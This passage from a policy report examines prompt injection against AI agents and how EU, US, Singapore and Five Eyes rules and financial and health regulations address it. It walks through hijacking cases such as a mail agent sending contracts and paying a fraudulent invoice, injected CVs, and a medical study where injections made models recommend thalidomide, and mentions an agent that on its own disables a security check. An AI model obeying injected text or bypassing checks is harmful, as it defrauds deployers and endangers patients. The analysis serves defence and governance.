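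She also asks the bank to recall the payment, which may succeed if the money has not been transferred again, but nobody can recall the contracts. The company can still tell the people they concern. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) lists notifying all affected parties among the recommended steps. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed.

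Stopping the agent and disabling its credentials prevent further harm, but they come 19 minutes too late for the contracts and the payment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a similar warning from the NIST workshop, that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A deployer can gain time by delaying irreversible actions. If the mail server had held messages to new addresses for an hour and the bank had held payments to new accounts for a day, the alarm at 9:20 would have been early enough to stop both. Most invoices can wait a day, but an urgent order for a hospital often can't.

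### A brake or a way to shift blame?

The Frontier Model Forum calls human oversight a core safeguard because a confirmation can stop a harmful action whether it results from an injection, a misunderstanding or faulty reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The experiments give this some support. People refused 45% of harmful requests even with the least informative of Hossain and colleagues' screens, and Operator's overseers almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. Despite its classifier's results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

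Critics reply that approval often protects the company more than the people whose money or data are at risk. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability". If the office worker approves the printer's payment from the agent's summary and the money is lost, her name is in the log as the approver, even though the developer built an agent that an invoice could hijack and her employer chose an approval screen that didn't show the account number. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* calls the lack of clear liability a "responsibility vacuum", in which no user, developer or deployer reliably answers for unsafe actions.

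This criticism is fair when someone approves dozens of routine actions a day based on the agent's own description. Such approvals may satisfy a legal duty of oversight, but they stop few attacks. The criticism is much less convincing when a company asks for only a few approvals a day, all for actions it cannot undo, and shows the approver a record that the agent cannot alter. No experiment has tested exactly this arrangement in a working organisation, but it removes missing information and too many requests, the two causes of failure with the most evidence.

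A company can test its approvers by occasionally inserting harmless false requests, much as Anthropic did, and counting how many they refuse. If they approve most test payments to unknown accounts, the company knows that this safeguard doesn't work and can hardly blame them when they approve a real attacker's request.

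## What do general laws and government guidance require?

Nearly everything governments have published about AI agents is voluntary guidance. The binding laws that can apply to agents cover AI, software or personal data in general, and legislators wrote most of them before agents were common. These laws place most duties on developers and fewer specific ones on deployers, although deployers decide what an agent can read and do.

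### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's main security rules cover only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally.

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants would normally be covered. Under Article 9, its provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the agent against metrics chosen in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Article 14 requires the agent to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to override or stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware that they may trust it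 too much. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands makes it doubtful that a simple approval button would count as effective oversight.

Article 15 comes closest to dealing with prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to alter their use, output or performance, such as a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The article also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't list prompt injection by name, but the general duty is broad enough to cover it.

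However, the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Security measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider cannot tell from the Act whether a 2% rate, for example, is acceptable. The provider must at least state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity it has tested and the level the deployer can expect. This could fill part of the disclosure gap Staufer and colleagues found.

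Article 26 gives the deployer fewer duties. The recruiter must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the agent. If the agent appears to present a risk, the recruiter must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The recruiter must also keep any of the agent's automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

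These duties require the deployer to limit the agent's permissions only if the provider's instructions require it. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative, but it does not control what applicants put in their CVs.

### When is an agent high-risk?

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra. The model by itself is never a high-risk system under the Act, which covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. An agent built on the model is an AI system and is usually classified by its intended purpose.

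Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the areas that the Act treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit assessment, pricing in life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. AI systems can also be high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, or are themselves regulated products such as medical devices.

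A company that builds its own CV-ranking agent from a rented model has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. A company can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose a vendor forbids customers to use its general office agent for hiring, but a personnel department uses it to rank applicants anyway. Article 25 makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, because the company changed the agent's purpose. Since the vendor clearly ruled out this use, it does not have to hand over its technical documentation, and the company would be responsible for the security of a system that it cannot inspect.

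The Act classifies an agent by its intended use, not by what a hijacker could make it do. The mail-sorting agent is probably not high-risk, even if it can send confidential contracts and pay invoices, because office correspondence and payments are not on the Act's list. The Act also exempts some systems in listed areas if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not profile people. An agent that only files applications into folders might be exempt, even though a hijacker could use it to delete them.

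Many vendors advertise agents that can perform almost any office task, and it is still unclear how specific a purpose has to be to count in classification. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, but a draft cannot settle the question.

### The later dates and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

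One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, including the one on cybersecurity, are still in development. ETSI, another European standards body, has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, but a provider that follows them is not presumed to comply with the Act.

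The new dates are fixed, according to Legal 500, so the rules will apply even if the cybersecurity standard is late again. Providers would then have to work out for themselves what Article 15 requires for agents.

Many agents may also fall outside the rules because they were released early. A high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though stricter rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. The Act might therefore not cover a recruitment agent launched in November 2027, even though it would cover an identical one launched a month later. Agents change often, so their coverage depends largely on whether a new model or an added tool counts as a significant design change. A deployer might even postpone a useful security update to avoid the risk of bringing its agent under the Act.

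Some parts of the Act already apply. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A course on prompt injection could be one such measure, but it would not restrict what an agent can do. Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also carry out adversarial testing. These tests concern large-scale dangers from the model, so they do not directly check whether a particular company's agent will forward the company's contracts to a stranger.

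### Software and data protection law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. It binds manufacturers, not the companies that use their products. The Act would normally cover a coding agent that customers install on their computers, but it may not cover an agent offered only as an online service, unless the agent is part of a covered product.

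Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so customers and researchers won't necessarily see them. The duty does not cover flaws exploited only by researchers who had permission. A case like EchoLeak, with no known victims, would probably not have required a report of an exploited vulnerability.

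The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products must have secure default settings, a limited attack surface and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment. The requirement on known vulnerabilities is difficult to apply to language models. If David C is right that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, a strict reading could keep almost every agent off the market. A looser reading that counts only specific, fixable flaws would leave out the general weakness that makes agents easy to hijack. It is unclear whether cases like the planted file in the Downloads folder would count as vulnerabilities, because the researchers who found it believe vendors have nothing to patch.

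The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does bind deployers and has applied since 2018. Any organisation that processes personal data must protect it with security measures appropriate to the risk and notify the authorities of most breaches. These duties apply when an organisation's agent reads an inbox containing names and addresses. Like Article 15, the GDPR sets a broad security duty and doesn't specify measures against prompt injection. It also offers little protection when an attacker steals money or confidential designs without affecting personal data.

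### The Five Eyes guidance

The most detailed government advice on agents is the voluntary guidance that the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and its four "Five Eyes" intelligence partners published on 1 May 2026. It is for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the risks into five groups, and the last column of the table gives one control they recommend for each.

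| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | Short-lived credentials for high-impact actions |
| Design and configuration | The system relies on old permission checks or poor separation between agents | Check permission again at every request |
| Behavior | The agent misreads its goal, finds a harmful shortcut or follows an attacker | Explicit limits that the agent cannot override |
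| Structure | An error or attack spreads through connected agents and tools | Isolate high-risk agents from one another |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which step caused the harm | Combined logs that agents cannot alter |

The groups overlap, as one of the agencies' examples shows. A company lets an agent install software patches and gives it permission to write almost anywhere on its computers. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no authority to request the second. The agencies place this under behavior, but it is equally a problem of excess privilege, and the missing logs will later make it a problem of accountability.

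The agencies recommend several layers of protection for such cases. Developers should rank instructions, assign trust levels to data sources and add filters for prompt injection, though the agencies expect that even good control of inputs will only partially mitigate many of the common risks. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and systems should refuse any agent not listed in a trusted register. The designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that none do. Requests to delete logs should require human approval.

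The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Applied strictly, this would rule out many of the deployments that the surveys describe, including most agents with access to confidential mail. The advice also conflicts with the agencies' remark that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend that a person and several agents approve any high-stakes action, a safeguard that would be unnecessary if agents were used only for low-risk tasks.

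The conclusion of the guidance suggests a way to reconcile these statements. It advises organisations to deploy agents step by step, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. On this reading, organisations start with low-risk work, and the other controls are for those that go further. This approach is sensible, but an operator could use it to justify almost any pace of expansion. The agencies advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but do not define a threshold for "low-risk". A power company that already depends on an agent would have to decide for itself whether the advice means withdrawing the agent.

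They also suggest that organisations consider whether they need an agent at all. Dropping a repetitive process that has little value may be safer than automating it.

### American work on standards

In the United States, CAISI and the rest of NIST have been preparing guidance for agents since early 2026. In January, CAISI asked for public comments. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the request covered threats, technical controls, assessment methods, deployment safeguards and research priorities. CAISI identified hijacking as one of the risks. In February, it also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Like the request for comments, the initiative created no duties for anyone.

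Work on agent identity has produced the most concrete results so far. NIST asked in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how organisations could identify agents on their systems and whether existing standards could manage the agents' access. It received more than 600 responses. In a first blog post in August, NIST warned that "model-only" guardrails could not yet fully solve agents' security problems.

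*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed this with ten principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their main ideas. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the person it works for but traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. A system outside the agent should decide what it may do, a person should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should be unable to change the record of its actions.

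Under these principles, the mail agent would no longer run with all of the office worker's own permissions. The mail and payment systems would identify the agent as acting for her and could refuse requests that they would accept from her directly. This would limit an attacker considerably. But some attacks work within the access an agent already has, whereas the article describes prompt injection as a way of tricking an agent into expanding its reach. If the agent is allowed to pay invoices, an altered account number can redirect a payment even when the agent's identity is genuine, its access is temporary and its log is accurate.

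According to the guidance, existing standards and technology cannot yet fully satisfy every principle. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide with example designs. Until these are available, deployers have a useful description of a well-designed system but not complete instructions for building one.

NIST is also planning control overlays for agents. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the agency's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular technology. Many organisations already use the catalogue, so they could use an overlay to see which controls to change for an agent and how. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes both as systems that act with limited human supervision, but it doesn't include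 any controls for them. After more than a year, the project page lists no draft for agents. Apart from the original concept paper, the only draft listed is an outline for predictive AI, such as software that estimates credit risk.

Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a broader draft profile, covering agents and other AI, that adds AI risks to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The profile is not binding either, but the article suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use it as a benchmark when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

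### What counts as an incident?

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices and uses "super intelligence", the new US federal term for AI. According to the guidance, the practices may also apply to deployers, although they are not the main audience.

The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent's uninstructed actions break limits that the operator set to restrict its task or ensure human oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face would fit this definition. A hijacking does not, because a footnote includes the attacker's text among instructions.

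The distinction has a reasonable basis. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, an information system or its data are the target. The remedies may also differ. A developer might need to retrain a model that goes beyond its task without being prompted to, while a deployer that has been attacked needs to shut out the attacker.

The person handling the alarm may not know which kind of incident it is. The technician who gets an alert at 9:20 sees two missing contracts and an odd payment. She may need hours to find the email that caused them, and if the attacker's text has disappeared from the agent's records, she may never find it. Some cases will be mixed, for example when an injected instruction asks for one file and the agent, without being told to, disables a security check to reach it. An organisation would do better to respond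 to both kinds the same way at first and classify the incident later.

The exclusion could have effects beyond the guidance, because National Law Review expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If an insurance policy covered "control incidents" and copied the definition, that coverage might not apply to a customer whose agent was hijacked.

Hijacking does fall under the ordinary federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST quotes in the next footnote. The definition covers violations of security policies and any event that unlawfully jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, whatever the method of attack. Forwarding the contracts is a loss of confidentiality, and storing the attacker's account number in the agent's memory is a loss of integrity.

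That definition comes from a law about federal agencies, which must report such incidents. Private companies have narrower duties. Every state requires companies to notify people when someone obtains certain kinds of their personal data. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. Regulators of particular industries add further duties. But if a small private firm's agent pays €4,180 to a fraudster and no personal data are exposed, the firm may not have to report it to any authority. The voluntary practices encourage companies to share information with NIST about control incidents and near misses, but that category also excludes this fraud.

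### Do state laws reach deployers?

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, describe their assessments of catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

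A company that only uses one of these models does not become a frontier developer, so neither law regulates how it deploys an agent. The harms the laws cover are also far more serious than those most hijackings cause. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A manipulated agent that emptied a hospital's accounts would fall far below these thresholds. The laws may help deployers indirectly if developers publish more about their models, but the published frameworks do not have to include attack success rates for agents.

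Colorado's 2024 AI law included rules for deployers, but it addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

### Singapore's alternative

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and helping users act responsibly.

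The risk assessment considers the agent's area of work, but also its access to sensitive data and outside systems, its autonomy, and whether people can reverse its actions. The mail agent is probably outside the EU's high-risk category, but it would raise concerns on several of these points. The deployer should then restrict the agent's tools and data and choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The authority also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has worked well before.

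The framework is more permissive than the Five Eyes guidance, since it contains no general advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks and lets the organisation decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This makes it easier to follow for a bank or hospital that has already decided to use agents, but that organisation also benefits from the agent, and nobody has to check its decision.

### Should the minimum be binding?

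Supporters of binding rules can point out that voluntary advice has achieved little so far. The Five Eyes agencies call strong governance, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", but many companies in the surveys could not even list their agents. The people at risk often cannot insist on better protection because they don't know that an agent is involved. Competition also discourages companies from restricting their agents, because those that do bear the cost while careless rivals launch sooner. The response to SQL injection was similarly slow.

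Opponents argue that rules can come too early. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real". She says the EU gained time but did not fix the underlying problem. Companies that face unclear duties and large fines may give up on useful agents, and small firms have fewer lawyers to work out what is allowed.

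A law could also preserve a poor safeguard. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. If a legislature had required human approval for every command that a coding agent runs, companies would have had to keep the weaker measure, and perhaps exhaust the people approving the commands. Separated designs like CaMeL are only a year or two old, and better ones may follow.

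A detailed rule may soon be outdated. A legislature can avoid this by requiring a result and leaving the method open, as the EU did in Article 15, but such a rule may be too vague to enforce. Companies also do not know what meets the requirement until someone writes a standard, and the EU had to postpone its rules partly because the standards were late.

This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a particular filter or approval screen, but much weaker against duties that would remain useful with any technology, such as keeping a list of agents, being able to stop them, preserving their logs and reporting serious hijackings. A reporting duty would also help resolve the dispute, because nobody can currently say how often attackers succeed or which safeguards failed. It would still burden companies, and they could report only the attacks they noticed.

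Courts may create some obligations without new legislation. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and Mondaq expects the same of NIST's draft profile. A company that ignored such well-known advice could then find it harder to defend itself in court. This would put pressure on deployers whose victims can identify the cause of their loss, but victims of an undetected data theft are unlikely to sue.

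The table compares the main instruments. The first seven rows cover binding law and the rest cover voluntary guidance.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Since when | Provisions on manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties on providers | Providers, including companies that build their own agents | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system's use or output; no required success rate |
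| EU AI Act, high-risk duties on deployers | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Same dates | Oversight, monitoring and logs; no specific duty on prompt injection |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025 | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026; security requirements from 11 December 2027 | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities; no specific duty on prompt injection |
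| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | 25 May 2018 | Security appropriate to the risk, for personal data only |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | None for deployed agents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 | None for deployed agents |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody | Published 22 January 2026 | Limits on tools and data, testing and human checkpoints |
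| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | Published 1 May 2026 | Filters, trust levels for data, least privilege and human approval |
| US incident practices | Nobody | Published 16 October 2026 | Prompt injection excluded as the primary cause of a control incident |
| NIST's identity principles | Nobody | Published 27 October 2026 | Separate identity, minimal access and access decisions outside the agent |
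| NIST's control overlays for agents | Nobody | No draft listed | None yet |

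## Do the rules for finance, health care and critical infrastructure close the gap?

Banks, hospitals and power companies had strict rules long before they had AI agents. Few of these rules mention prompt injection, but some protect against it by limiting what can happen no matter who gives the order. Others work only if a person notices a problem or software behaves predictably, and neither is certain once an agent does the work.

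### Agents in banks and brokerages

Banks have moved from virtual assistants to using AI for regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, describes a more autonomous use in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Trade execution agents analyse the market, choose a strategy and place orders, with varying human oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents and systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to interest bank examiners most.

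A fraud hold is often the last check before stolen money leaves a bank. An agent that releases holds may have to read the customer's explanation, and a thief who has taken over the account can hide a prompt injection in it. An injection that works once may work on many similar cases, so hundreds of transfers could go out overnight. Whole markets are also at risk. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a warning from US Senator Ruben Gallego that agents searching for risk could set off a run on banks. An attacker might try to start a run by planting false news about a bank in sources that many depositors' agents read.

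### Financial rules in force

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It covers an agent like any other software the company runs. The company must limit access to what approved functions need, look for unusual activity, control software changes, and test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year. Companies selected by regulators must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The company's management remains responsible even if an outside supplier provides the agent.

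These duties are binding and would catch many careless deployments. But DORA sets no test for prompt injection, and an agent's model may change several times between yearly tests. Companies must report only major incidents, so the €4,180 payment to an account falsely presented as the printer's would not qualify by itself. DORA binds the bank but not its business customers, whose own agents may send it fraudulent orders.

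US bank regulators have relied mostly on advice. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused quantitative model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* explains that regulators will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

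The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers by potential harm and autonomy. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework lists prompt injection as a particular concern where agents can execute transactions, and says that one-time testing may be insufficient for systems that keep changing. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* includes circuit breakers, rate limits and restricted permissions among the suggested safeguards.

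The OCC's advice matches the technical evidence well, but banks don't have to follow it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the framework describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners can still press banks in private. Before the framework appeared, they were already asking banks what limits they placed on agents and how they could shut the agents down, according to Reuters sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Outsiders can't see the answers, so they can't tell whether the questions have led to better protection.

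Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms must meet the expectations on oversight, inventories and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on testing, monitoring and human control a year later. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the inventory must name the people accountable for each system and that risk assessments must consider that system's autonomy. MAS guidelines are not law, but failing to follow them can count against a firm in supervision.

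Under these guidelines, a basic policy is enough for uses such as proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes, where poor performance is unlikely to cause serious harm. Firms should be careful with this exception, because the assistant in the EchoLeak case was used for similarly modest tasks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is still developing its guidance on AI agents. It plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that MAS published with financial companies in July. The white paper proposes safeguards for what agents do while they are running but does not require firms to adopt them.

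### Limits that already work on trading agents

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule would block some orders from hijacked trading agents. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks that reject orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be errors. The broker must control these checks itself. If an injected sentence makes an agent order a thousand times too many shares, the checks should block the order before it reaches the exchange. EU rules on algorithmic trading also require limits and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

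The legislators and regulators behind these rules expected software to fail, as it did in 2012 at the broker Knight Capital, where faulty software cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight lacked the controls the rule required. The loss involved no attacker or language model, but a limit on orders would have reduced it whatever the cause.

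A hijacked agent can still make bad trades below the limit. An attacker who owns nearly worthless shares could plant false news about them and sell them to agents that act on it. Each agent's order is within the limit and comes from an authorised account, so the automatic checks would not reject it. FINRA's general duty of supervision applies, but FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) states that it creates no new requirements for agents. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, track their decisions and restrict their actions, but leaves the choice of method to the firms.

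### When a second approver adds little

Companies often split a payment between two people, one who enters it and one who approves it. This separation of duties guards against both dishonesty and error. If the first approver misses a fraudulent payment with probability p, and the second misses it with probability q when the first has already done so, the payment passes both with probability

p × q

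Suppose a fraudulent invoice fools the first approver 2% of the time. If the second approver is equally careful and fails independently, the fraud succeeds in 0.04% of cases. But two agents that read the same invoice are unlikely to fail independently. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. If the second agent were fooled in 44% of the cases where the first was, the fraud would succeed in 0.88% of cases, 22 times as often. These numbers are only an illustration, since the competition did not test approvers, but they show why a company should not treat a second agent's approval as equivalent to a second person's.

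### Who bears the loss?

Suppose the office worker's agent pays the altered invoice through her employer's bank account, using access the employer gave it. The bank receives a valid order from an authorised customer. The employer will probably bear the loss, although courts have not yet settled how payment law applies to hijacked agents.

Under the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The employer agreed to let the agent submit payments, though it could argue that it never agreed to pay a criminal. If the bank sends the money to the account number in the order, the directive generally treats the payment as correctly executed. The bank must then make reasonable efforts to recover the money but does not have to refund it.

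Newer EU rules ought to help. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn the payer of a mismatch before the payer authorises a transfer. The false invoice names the printer but gives the attacker's account, so the bank would normally issue a warning. A person would probably then phone the printer, but an agent might process the warning as ordinary text and continue. A bank that failed to give the required warning must refund the payer, but one that gave it is not liable for sending the money to the wrong payee. The employer could therefore lose its best claim against the bank because of the agent's mistake. An employer can prevent this by using ordinary software to hold any mismatched payment until a person checks it. Business customers that submit payments in batches can opt out of the name check, but that would be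 a poor choice for one that uses an agent.

In the United States, a business usually bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Consumers have stronger protection, but the law generally does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account. It is unclear how this applies when software, rather than a person, has that access and acts on a stranger's instructions. FedScoop reports that lawmakers are already worried about outside agents taking unauthorised actions in consumers' accounts. Britain's scheme for refunding bank transfer fraud raises a similar problem, because it covers consumers whom a fraudster deceives into paying, and a hijacked agent may pay without the consumer being deceived.

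When the hijacked agent belongs to the bank, however, the EU directive requires the bank to restore any money the agent transfers without the customer's order, normally by the end of the next business day. The bank controls the agent and pays for its failure, so it has a strong reason to restrict what the agent can do. In the first case, the employer has the same incentive but much less information, because another company built the agent. The employer may try to recover the money from that company, but software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability. Insurance may not cover the rest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that standard policies leave significant gaps for this kind of risk.

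### Agents in health care

Hospitals mostly use language models to draft visit notes and letters, prepare replies to patients and assign billing codes. Agents that examine a patient's case and choose treatment are largely still in research. For example, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares an agent called MIRA with physicians, but another AI agent simulates the patients using hospital discharge letters.

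The worst plausible result of a manipulated input is a death from the wrong treatment, which could happen even if the agent has no authority to prescribe. The clinic agent described earlier, which files letters and updates records, could delete an allergy from a patient's record. The hospital's ordering software checks that record, so it would then approve a drug the patient is allergic to. Attackers could also hide instructions where no clinician would look. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* mentions images and their metadata as possible hiding places.

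### The thalidomide test

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports the best controlled test of such manipulation in medical advice. The researchers scripted conversations between a patient and a language model in 12 situations. The attacker tried to make the model recommend treatments ranging from red ginseng for a patient with diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In each situation, the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

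Each injection altered the patient's request for treatment before it reached the model. Some injections used the patient's circumstances to make a bad recommendation sound reasonable, while others supplied invented studies or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model's next answer recommended the unsafe treatment.

The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time, and Claude gave it in 30 of 36 conversations. Without an injection, the models gave such advice in only four of 108 conversations, so ordinary medical errors explain very little of the result. In 75 conversations, the unsafe advice persisted after the patient asked about safety. Some of the paper's breakdowns by severity do not match its list of situations, so the overall figure is the most reliable.

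These were small, cheap models, so the researchers also tried the thalidomide case on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a refined attack. It worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini and four of five on Claude. Better models evidently did not solve the problem, but 15 attempts at a single case cannot establish a general success rate, and developers have released newer models since.

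The attack on the larger models also assumed an unusually powerful attacker, who used malicious code in the patient's browser to insert hidden instructions into the first message. An attacker with that much control could probably change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The experiment therefore shows more about how the model responds to false evidence than about how easily a stranger could deliver it.

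Most importantly, the models were tested in simulated patient exchanges, where they had no patient records or tools and could not order a drug. In a hospital, a clinician and a pharmacist would normally see a prescription before the patient received it, and thalidomide is subject to special restrictions. But a deployed hospital agent reads many more documents and may be able to change records, so its risk could be higher or lower than 94.4%. Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge does not protect it from injected instructions, though it does not reliably show how many patients an attacker could harm.

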